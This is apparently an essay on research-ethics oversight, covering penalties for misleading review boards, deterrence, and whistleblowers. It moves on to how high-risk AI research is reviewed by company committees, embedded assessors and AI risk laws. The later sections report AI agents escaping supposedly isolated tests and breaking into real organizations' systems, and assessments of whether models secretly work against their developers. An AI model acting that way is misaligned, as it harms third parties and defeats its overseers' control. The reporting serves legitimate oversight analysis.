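| Criminal prosecution for a false statement | A knowing and willful lie about something material, in a matter under federal jurisdiction | Eric Poehlman, an obesity researcher, received a year and a day in prison in 2006 |

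The heavier penalties are rare. The FDA can disqualify an investigator from testing any product it regulates, but in most years it disqualifies only a handful of people. The criminal law on false statements, section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, allows up to five years in prison. Poehlman had put invented data in grant applications. Paul Kornak's case was closer to the work of a review board. As a research coordinator at a veterans' hospital in Albany, New York, he falsified medical records so that ineligible patients could join drug trials, and one of them died. Kornak pleaded guilty to making a false statement, fraud and criminally negligent homicide, and was sentenced in 2005 to almost six years in prison. Prosecutions solely for lying in an ethics application are much harder to find.

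The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. Duke's settlement under the Act concerned fabricated data in grant applications and reports. The law covers reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance as well as lies, but not honest mistakes. A university therefore cannot protect itself by choosing not to look. The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could affect the decision to pay. For this reason, the United States Government has funding recipients agree in advance that compliance with its 2026 pathogen policy is material, although a court would still consider whether the breach actually mattered.

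A lie to a private board may break no specific law. The Common Rule sets out how institutions must handle noncompliance but does not make it a crime to mislead an IRB. If the study has federal money or tests an FDA-regulated product, section 1001 may still apply, because courts have extended it to some false statements made to private bodies that carry out federal programs. If a company funds the chat study itself, the study probably has no such federal link. General fraud laws mostly concern schemes to obtain money or property, and a board's approval is arguably neither. The psychologist might face only the loss of her job or a claim that she broke a contract with the board.

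The federal definition of research misconduct covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, but a false account of how a team obtained consent often fits none of them.

Britain has a more direct rule for drug trials. Regulations dating from 2004 make it an offense to give an ethics committee false or misleading information in an application, if the information is relevant and the error is material. The question of whether a committee counts as part of the government therefore doesn't arise. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and a person who took all reasonable precautions has a defense. Prosecutions appear to be very rare, and the offense does not cover psychology experiments.

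Penalties also often fall on someone other than the person who made the false statement. In Chicago and at Duke, the universities paid. When a researcher gains a publication and her employer pays the fine, she has less reason to be careful than the size of the fine suggests.

### The deterrence condition

Economists who study crime compare what a person gains from an offense with what she can expect to lose. Let *G* be the gain from a misstatement, *a* the probability of an audit, *d* the probability that an audit finds the misstatement, and *L* the loss if it does. A purely self-interested applicant is deterred when

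*a* × *d* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose the psychologist can avoid a redesign by not mentioning in her application the participants who left her pilot study angry. The redesign would cost her $20,000 in time and lost work, so she gains that much by omitting them.

| Audit probability | Probability that the audit finds the misstatement | Overall chance of discovery | Loss needed to deter | Loss needed in her case |
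|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 in 10 | More than 10 times the gain | More than $200,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 in 5 | More than 5 times the gain | More than $100,000 |
| 1 in 600 | 0.4 | 1 in 1,500 | More than 1,500 times the gain | More than $30 million |

The pathogen policy allows audits of at most 25 percent of negative attestations. Between 2010 and 2021, an organization's yearly chance of a routine OHRP visit was slightly less than one in 600, and even a visit covers only some of the organization's studies.

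Losing five years of funding could easily cost a scientist $200,000, so the penalties in the pathogen policy might deter misstatement at the full audit rate. No penalty could deter it at a rate of 1 in 600, because hardly any researcher has $30 million to lose. Doubling the fines would change nothing at that rate, so a legislature would have to pay for more or better audits.

Better audits may be the cheaper choice, since doubling *d* helps exactly as much as doubling *a*. But an audit of laboratory records works only if the records are usable. In conference abstracts from the federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2004), one team reported on 70 interviews with university officials who investigate misconduct. Half of the officials had encountered problems with research records that significantly impaired an inquiry, most often incomplete documentation. A board that requires good records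 when it approves a study therefore also makes a later audit more likely to work.

### What the formula leaves out

Colleagues can also discover a lie. If there is a 5 percent chance that one of them reports the psychologist, her overall chance of discovery rises to just over 5 percent, and the loss needed to deter her falls from 1,500 times her gain to about 20 times. With audits at 1 in 600, nearly all of that deterrence comes from colleagues.

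*L* can also include damage to reputation, which may outweigh any fine for a scientist whose next grant depends on her good name. But it does little to deter someone who expects to leave research soon.

Honest error does not fit the formula. A virologist who believes her virus cannot become resistant sees no gain in misstating the risk and expects no penalty. A heavy penalty may make her check more carefully, but it may also make her hide a mistake once she notices it. If the penalty is $200,000 and the chance of discovery is 1 in 10, silence has an expected cost of $20,000. If reporting the mistake would cost her more than that, she is financially better off saying nothing. Penalties for people who report their own errors therefore have to be far lower than penalties for people who are caught. The pathogen policy allows an honest oversight to be punished as heavily as a lie, and it does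 not promise leniency to someone who reports late. NIH's plan for confidential near-miss reports is more sensible on this point.

Milder responses to error already exist. *New data on IRB members perceptions of violations* recommends that researchers who depart from a protocol give the board a plan to prevent a repetition, based on an analysis of the cause, even when the departure was not serious. According to SOCRA, a professional society for clinical research staff, Washington University School of Medicine used a $500,000 NIH grant to start a training program in 2013 for researchers with serious compliance violations. Such programs suit people who were careless or overworked, but they are a poor response to forged signatures.

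### Whether researchers think this way

Gordon (2014), in *Rational Choice and Moral Decision-Making in Research*, tested the economic account on 581 psychologists and sociologists at 40 American research universities. The participants read nine short stories about an untenured professor who does something questionable. For each, they judged how likely they would be to do the same, how wrong it was, how likely it was to be discovered and what would follow.

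In one story, the IRB approves a consent form for one group of young people, and the professor uses it with a slightly older group without telling the board. Respondents put the chance that an administrator or oversight committee would find out at 31 percent on average. If the professor was found out, they estimated a 59 percent chance of formal censure by a review committee, a 35 percent chance of a temporary ban on research and a 9 percent chance of dismissal. Multiplying these averages gives roughly an 18 percent chance of censure and a 3 percent chance of dismissal.

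Conscience influenced the answers more than those estimates did. The perceived chance of detection did not predict what people said they would do in most of the stories. Their moral judgment predicted it in all nine, and expected shame or embarrassment predicted it in eight. In the consent-form story, each step toward "very wrong" on a five-point scale lowered the stated likelihood of copying the professor by about 7 percentage points.

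Outside penalties mattered in only three stories, including the one about the IRB, and mainly for people who saw little wrong with the act. Penalties made no difference among those who thought it very wrong. Gordon concludes that universities should spend more effort on moral discussion and less on reciting rules, but that checks after approval are useful where researchers see a requirement as mere procedure.

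The respondents were answering questions about imaginary situations, and at most about a third of the people invited took part. In a smaller survey of 72 faculty members, *Perceptions of research misconduct* (Gordon and Harton, 2015), biologists on average put the chance that they would let a student skip IRB approval for an added sample at 14 percent, and social scientists put it at 10 percent. These averages can mislead, because the answers varied so widely that a minority of willing people probably accounts for much of both figures.

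Detection looks more important in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands. Its questions about fabrication and falsification used a method that adds chance to each answer, so that no single "yes" proves misconduct. About 4 percent of researchers had fabricated data in the previous three years, and about 4 percent had falsified data. The odds of either were 38 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in how likely researchers thought reviewers were to detect bad practice. These reviewers were probably mostly journal referees. The link could also run the other way, since researchers who cheat without being caught learn how little reviewers notice.

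### The IRB paradox

If penalties matter mostly to people who see nothing wrong in breaking a rule, a board can weaken its position by making its rules look foolish. Keith-Spiegel and Koocher (2005) made a version of this argument in *The IRB Paradox*, arguing that researchers who feel unjustly treated may deceive a board and that boards will rarely detect it. Trying too hard to protect participants could then leave them less safe.

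Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher's evidence began with stories that researchers told them. Keith-Spiegel's *Over regulating can put subjects at risk* (2006) describes an investigator who considered her IRB arrogant and collected most of her data as ordinary coursework. When something looked interesting, she asked the board for permission to use existing data. Another investigator buried the elements he expected the board to dislike under tedious detail, or left them out. In a worse case, from Koocher's *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), a researcher who had lost two appeals submitted a paper with made-up data and reported that he had followed the IRB's requirements. These stories show that such deception happens, but not how often.

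A reviewer could have questioned the coursework data without accusing anyone by asking when students completed the assignment, what it taught them, and whether the course had included it before the investigator became interested in the topic.

#### The follow-up studies

According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the two psychologists then designed three studies. These were a large survey of what scientists want from an IRB, an experiment with an invented case, and a pilot project to collect more incidents.

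In an anonymous survey of scientists with federal grants, 886 researchers rated the importance of 45 possible qualities of a review board. Fairness and respectful treatment ranked highest, and protecting research participants ranked seventh. Researchers who take protection for granted may give higher ratings to whatever their own boards lack, so the ranking is weaker evidence of indifference to participants than it seems.

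The experiment came closer to testing the paradox. Social and behavioral scientists read about an investigator who committed some form of misconduct after his IRB turned him down. The researchers varied how fairly the board had treated him, and predicted that readers would sympathize with him more and judge his misconduct less serious when the board had been unfair. Readers did sympathize more, Keith-Spiegel said, "even though they disagreed with what he did". The experiment did not test whether unfair treatment would lead readers to lie to their own boards.

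#### Later evidence on fairness

Brian Martinson and colleagues looked for the same pattern among researchers. In 2002 they sent a survey to 7,760 young scientists with NIH support, and 47 percent replied. *Scientists' perceptions of organizational justice and self-reported misbehaviors* reports that those who saw their rewards, or the procedures for deciding them, as unfair admitted to more misbehavior. *The importance of organizational justice in ensuring research integrity* (2010) reports the same result from a second survey, sent in 2006 and 2007 to 5,000 faculty members at 50 leading American universities.

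The association seems to be real but modest. *Dark Tetrad and workplace deviance* cites pooled results from workplaces in general, in which misbehavior had a correlation of −0.22 with fair procedures and −0.28 with fair outcomes. Squaring those figures shows that fairness is associated with about 5 and 8 percent of the variation in misbehavior. None of these surveys establishes that unfairness causes the lying, since people who break rules may prefer to remember the rules as unjust.

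A board can improve how it treats researchers without first settling the question of cause, because the remedies take little effort. Keith-Spiegel recommends publishing the review procedure, explaining every refusal and hearing the researcher's objections. She described an IRB that announced refusals on a form letter with an X in a box marked "Disapproved". The Common Rule already forbids this, since it requires a board to give its reasons for a refusal and let the investigator respond. Koocher also recommends that boards vote, because waiting for consensus lets one outspoken member block a study.

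Courtesy to applicants should not make a review board lenient. Koocher describes lax boards with the attitude that "we know everyone here", which fairly describes how a prominent scientist gets an easy review.

### The case against boards, and the reply

Some critics think that treating researchers more courteously would not be enough. The historian Zachary Schrag argues in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that US officials imposed rules designed for medicine on the social sciences without first establishing that interviews and observation were causing comparable harm. Wynn (2011), in *Ethnographers' Experiences of Institutional Ethics Oversight*, quotes a similar complaint from 1977, when an officer of the American Anthropological Association testified that IRB review was "inappropriate for ethnographic research". An anthropologist who lives in a village for a year cannot list her questions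 in advance, so if a board demands a fixed protocol, her application will almost certainly become inaccurate.

Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, goes further in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) and would abolish the system. He argues that boards delay research that would save lives, answer to nobody and have never shown that they prevent enough harm to justify having them. A well-known case supports his view. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University introduced a short checklist for inserting catheters, with steps such as handwashing, in more than 100 Michigan intensive care units, and bloodstream infections fell by up to two-thirds. In 2007 OHRP decided that the university had wrongly treated the project as exempt, and data collection stopped for several months.

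Boards can also make consent worse. Spellecy and May (2012) list complaints about consent forms so long that they hinder understanding, and about changes unrelated to safety. When different boards demand different changes to one trial, its sites may no longer be doing the same experiment.

Delay is easier to measure than most of these burdens, but harder to blame on boards alone. According to ORI, Wayne Sullender and colleagues prepared two studies of West Nile virus, which infects people only during part of the year. Local approval took about two months for each study, and most sites missed the 2003 season. But the season had already begun before the protocols were written and federally approved, and the investigators held the applications for about as much of the two months as the boards did.

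Defenders of review answer that nobody has shown that researchers would behave as well without boards, just as nobody has shown that boards save lives. Schneider's alternatives, such as lawsuits and professional discipline, mostly begin after someone has been hurt. Openness without prior review has a poor record too. The doctors in the Tuskegee syphilis study published their results in medical journals for decades while the men went untreated.

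Both sides are right, but about different kinds of research. For a survey about shopping habits, a month's delay is a real drawback and review prevents almost no harm. For the first human trial of a modified virus, the board may be the only body without a stake in going ahead. Schrag makes a strong case for exempting more social science, but if boards were abolished, as Schneider proposes, participants in dangerous trials would have to rely on remedies that came too late for Jesse Gelsinger.

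### Heavier forms or more checking

After a scandal, an institution can add questions to its application form or check more of the answers. Adding questions is easier, because applicants do most of the extra work and the institution can point to the new form. But the extra questions burden every honest researcher and do little to stop anyone willing to give false answers. If Keith-Spiegel and Koocher are right, they may also lead some otherwise honest researchers to lie.

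Suppose a board handles 600 applications a year and its staff spend an hour on a general risk questionnaire for each. Dropping the questionnaire would free 600 hours, enough to audit 60 studies a year, or 1 in 10, if each audit takes ten hours. With a 0.4 chance of finding a misstatement, the loss needed to deter falls to 25 times the gain. The psychologist would still have to expect a loss of more than $500,000, so the audits would not be enough on their own, but that is far less than $30 million.

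Precise questions are worth keeping if the board is prepared to check the answers, because an authority can later punish a false answer. The board could drop most other questions. Similarly, the National Academies' *Responsible Research* (2003) found that IRBs had taken on tasks nobody intended for them and urged full committees to concentrate on ethics.

Audits can feel as insulting as forms, particularly to an applicant who thinks the board has singled her out. Random selection under a published rule avoids much of this. The board can audit risky studies at a higher rate, so long as applicants know the rate in advance. It should also tell them what it found overall, because audits deter misstatement only if applicants know about them.

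### Protecting people who report

A laboratory's own members see what happens every day, while even an audit of 1 study in 10 misses most studies in a given year. But members have a lot to lose by reporting what they see. Ryu Young-joon, a former member of Hwang Woo-suk's laboratory, tipped off the journalists who exposed Hwang's stem cell fraud and lost his hospital job in the backlash.

US law offers people who report misconduct some protection and occasionally a reward. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Joseph Thomas, a former Duke employee, received $33.75 million from the university's settlement. An employer who retaliates may have to reinstate the employee and pay double the lost wages. Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code also protects employees of federal contractors and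 grant recipients who report gross mismanagement, a legal violation connected with the grant, or a substantial danger to public health or safety.

Whistleblowers can easily fall outside these rewards and protections. The rewards depend on lost federal money, so no one is paid for revealing that a privately funded team lied about consent. A graduate student on a fellowship may not count as an employee. Section 4712 also protects only reports to certain recipients, including members of Congress, inspectors general and officials at the employer responsible for investigating misconduct, and it does not name review boards. A technician who tells only an IRB member may later have to argue that the member was such an official, so a board that receives a report should immediately tell the person where else to send it.

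Legal protection usually comes after the retaliation, and a student whose supervisor has stopped answering her emails cannot easily prove why. The institution's own procedure therefore matters at least as much. One abstract in the ORI collection distinguishes minimal policies, such as an instruction to report allegations to the department head, from useful ones, which explain whether a report can be anonymous and what to do if the department head is involved. The accused researcher also needs protection, because some reports are mistaken or malicious. An institution can copy the relevant records before telling her about the allegation, and then give her a full chance to answer.

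A board can also question junior staff instead of waiting for them to come forward. During a routine audit, someone from outside the department could speak privately to everyone who deals with participants or handles the data. Because everyone is interviewed, nobody is marked as an informer. The psychologist's assistant would probably never file a complaint about her, but he might well answer truthfully if an auditor asked when he started telling people he was a nurse.

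## Who reviews high-risk AI research now

A board approved the psychologist's study and can set conditions on it, so an auditor can question her assistant. High-risk AI research, which builds, draws out or tests AI abilities that could cause serious harm outside the laboratory, usually has no such board.

Suppose a computer scientist wants to train an AI model to break into computer networks, to measure how dangerous such a model could become and help others defend against it. If someone steals the model or she loses control of it, the victims could be hospitals and banks that had no part in her research. Who reviews her plan depends mainly on where she works and who pays her, and in some places nobody reviews it.

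### Why an IRB would probably never see it

The computer scientist collects information about software rather than living people, so her project has no human subjects under the Common Rule. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) gives boards a decision tree that would exclude her project at the second question, whether a study involves human participants.

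Recruiting people for an AI study would bring in an institutional review board (IRB) but would not change much. If a researcher paid 30 students to attack a practice network with a model's help, the board would look at the students' consent, pay and privacy. The approval criteria concern risks to subjects, so they would not cover the risk to a hospital that the model might later attack.

Companies do much of the research on the most capable models and pay for it themselves, so the Common Rule normally doesn't cover it. Other federal reviews don't make up for this. The 2026 pathogen policy, for instance, exempts most purely computational work.

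### What IRBs ask about AI

IRBs review AI that affects research participants, such as a chatbot that interviews patients or a program that reads their scans. Some universities have recently tightened this review.

In August 2025 the University of Washington issued guidance for AI studies led by its medical school that recruit its patients or use its medical data. It divides the development of an AI system into three stages. In the first, researchers explore data. In the second, they test the system without letting it influence anyone's care. In the third, the system may affect treatment. The IRB reviews only one stage at a time, and a team must file a new application or a modification before moving to the next. This is a good defense against drift, because approval to explore old records doesn't cover a trial on patients. The university also widened its reading of "human subject", since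 AI can sometimes identify people from records that don't name them. Some studies of such records now need review for the first time.

Since May 2026, applicants at the University of Michigan have had to state whether they use AI to conduct a study and where the tool comes from, according to the university's *AI Use in Human Research Studies*. They need an approved amendment before they change how they use it. They should also describe how they will tell participants about the AI, or justify not telling them. The Zurich team, which passed off AI comments on Reddit as human, would have had to put that justification in writing. But the form begins with the researcher's own answer about AI use, and a board has little reason to ask further questions if that answer is "No use of AI technology".

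The maker of a commercial AI tool can also update it during a study, so participants may be talking to a different model even though the researcher has not changed her protocol. Michigan expects a plan for monitoring the AI's performance, and a board could also ask for the exact version and the date of each update. However, the MRCT Center warns boards that complete information about proprietary systems may be unavailable.

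### Stanford's review of risks to society

Stanford University requires applicants to certain grant programs to complete a review of their project's risks to society before they can receive the money. Researchers write a short statement of the risks and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of faculty from several fields reads the statement and can send it back with questions. Michael Bernstein and colleagues described the scheme in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021).

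The computer scientist would have to write down that someone could steal her model. A panelist might then ask whether she could answer the same question with a weaker model trained to attack only an invented network, though an IRB has no duty to ask this.

Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals to a large AI grant program. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve the people a project would affect, dual use, and unrepresentative data. All 26 researchers who answered the survey were willing to go through the review again, and 15 of them (58 percent) said it had influenced the design of their project. With so few responses, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share is 37 to 77 percent. Respondents may also have answered favorably because their grants depended on the panel's review.

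The survey did not measure whether teams kept their promises or whether the review prevented any harm, and nobody appears to have published a study that does so since. The panel also depends on the applicant's account, as an IRB does. If the computer scientist writes that she will store the model on an isolated machine, the panel must take her word for it. She could also avoid the review by finding another funder.

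### Review at conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which gives the organizers some influence over projects that no board has approved. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, began requiring a statement on the broader impact of each paper. Technical reviewers could flag a paper for ethical problems. The organizers reported that, out of more than 9,000 submissions, they sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical scores to ethics reviewers. They rejected four of the 13 on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes.

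NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement in 2021 with a checklist on which authors state, among other things, whether they obtained IRB approval for any research on people. Reviewers at ICML and ICLR, the other two main machine-learning conferences, can also flag papers for ethics review.

All this comes too late to make an experiment safer. The computer scientist would submit her paper after training the model, and if NeurIPS rejected it, she could post it online the same day. Companies also keep some of their most sensitive work unpublished. The checklist is still useful because it records a specific answer that an editor could check against an IRB's records, as someone could have done with the approval number in Marseille.

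### Safety committees inside companies

At a leading AI company, the computer scientist's colleagues would review her project under rules the company wrote. Many developers have published such rules, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared them in December 2025. Typically, the company lists abilities that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model passes a set threshold.

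Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can accept or reject it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. A model with "high" ability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, but only a model at the next level, "critical", also needs them during development. OpenAI could therefore train and test a model that is highly capable of hacking before putting in place all the safeguards required for release.

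Some of this oversight is mandatory. In 2025 OpenAI signed a binding agreement with California's attorney general that requires an internal board committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of POLITICO's reporting. The committee can halt a release, but an experiment can do harm months earlier.

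Inside reviewers can read the code, question the team and see a test result the same day, which no IRB could do. But they work for the executives whose plans they judge. A board of directors is supposed to correct for this conflict of interest, yet the directors learn about the committee's work mainly from those same executives.

### What OpenAI's directors heard

In late 2022 OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed new models and features before release. According to an excerpt from the journalist Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*, published in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, which was not yet public. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

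Hagey described two similar episodes. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Nobody mentioned this during a six-hour board meeting, and the independent directors found out only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway afterward. Later, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers thought GPT-4 Turbo didn't need to go through the panel. Murati checked with the top lawyer, who denied having said so.

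In a first-hand account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for directors to know how well those processes were working.

Bret Taylor, who by then chaired OpenAI's board, replied that the company was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the old board's decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023 was not based on concerns about product safety or security. That conclusion does not show whether the directors had heard something false about the panel, since they could have dismissed him for other reasons. Toner voted for the dismissal, so she is not a neutral witness, but the panel's records could settle what it had approved. OpenAI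 does not appear to have published them.

Toner found the discrepancy with a single request, which she would not have needed to make if the panel had sent its decisions directly to the directors.

### Outside assessors

The companies have since given some outsiders access to their models. METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, after AI models had broken into outside systems during tests, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has.

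Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in October. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

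A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table's information on Anthropic comes from Reuters, and its information on OpenAI comes from the terms that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
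| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest training run of one kind | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
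| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of the company's own tests of model behavior | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These terms cover access and publication. An IRB can stop any study it oversees, but no assessor appears to have that power over an experiment. If METR's staff at Anthropic thought the hacking model was too dangerous to train, they could warn the company and eventually the public.

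#### Objections to OpenAI's terms

Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo's terms also let OpenAI withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

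Mowshowitz makes what may be the most important criticism, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. In the episodes Hagey described, OpenAI failed to follow them.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The point about standards is fair, since companies are inventing these arrangements as they go and no law required OpenAI to let anyone in. But the approved list is hard to defend, because the company may have left off the employee with the most worrying story.

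Apollo is also not allowed to publish what an employee tells it unless it can confirm the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that. This rule makes it harder for one employee's warning to reach the public, but it can also produce a formal company statement that a regulator could later compare with internal records.

Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outside safety researchers. All three see the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

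Both companies choose their own assessors. METR runs on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The boards in GAO's undercover test, by contrast, earned their money from the applicants.

#### A public report and a private one

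An earlier METR review shows what an outside reviewer with inside access can find. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

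In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration from automated R&D. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The published sentence may well have been true, but it left out Anthropic's doubt about a number that mattered for a safety threshold. Nobody could have discovered the omission from the public version alone.

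Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's second report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe how the redactions affected them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drives the speedup would hurt the company commercially and increase the danger by helping others go faster.

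McCandlish has a good case for hiding the methods, but that case is much weaker for the August report, because a competitor would have learned almost nothing from the sentence about plausibly exceeding two. Readers of the October report also have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they can't see. METR has no product to sell, so having its judgment is still better than having only the company's account.

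### Laws against misleading statements about AI risk

A company that gives a false account of its AI research may also break the law. Three recent laws apply most directly.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
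| Falsehoods it punishes | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the company's own framework | False statements by large developers | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied to authorities on request |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | For developers of general-purpose models, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
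| Does it reach research before release? | Partly | Partly | Mostly not |

#### California and New York

SB 53 requires large developers to adopt protocols for catastrophic risk, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law's penalties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest AI projects reach.

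SB 53 applies to some research before release because it covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use, and must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments. If the computer scientist's employer lied to the public by saying it kept its hacking model on an isolated network, the attorney general could sue. But nobody outside the company has to approve the experiment beforehand, and the law would not apply if the scientist did the same work with a smaller model at a university.

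A statement is not a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. This protects honest mistakes, which the pathogen policy does not. It also gives companies a reason to record the evidence behind their safety claims.

Under SB 53, companies must report losing control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury, although they must also report some cases in which a model deceives them. The rule may therefore not cover a model that breaks into another company's servers but hurts nobody. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after its own models had done something similar.

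New York's law had much higher maximum penalties when the legislature passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and an office within the state's financial regulator will oversee those developers.

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market. The largest models are an exception. Their developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the computing threshold for "systemic risk", which can happen during training.

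Companies can be fined for giving officials misleading information. A false claim in a blog post would not trigger these fines, although it might break consumer law. For AI systems, the fines go up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover. For general-purpose models, officials can demand documents, and false answers can bring fines of up to 3 percent of turnover. That is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

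#### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission appeared to have announced a penalty under these provisions. The first large case, which California filed against OpenAI on November 16, relies on older laws. It concerns the tests in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

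As part of its case, the state alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. If so, a reviewer with access to the monitoring records could have checked the assurance against them before the attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

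According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that OpenAI has made an extensive and transparent effort to address it. The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and change its practices under a court order. No court has ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

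The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively and will continue to do so. METR and Apollo can only report that a company has withheld something, but the attorney general can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over what it withheld.

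## How to review AI research without relying on the applicant's word

A review board has to judge an experiment before it starts, unlike a court, which can demand a company's records after an attack. In 2026, AI models broke into real organizations' systems during tests that the people in charge believed were isolated from the internet. Even an honest application for those tests would have contained a false statement about their safety.

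### A false safety statement without a lie

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can attack computer networks, partly to decide what safeguards the models need before release. In a typical test, the model has to find a piece of text hidden on a fictional company's network. Irregular, a security firm that works for several AI developers, built the tests that went wrong.

According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines it used had a live connection. A misunderstanding between the two companies caused the error, and neither knew about it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Three models entered the systems of three real organizations. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organization's working data.

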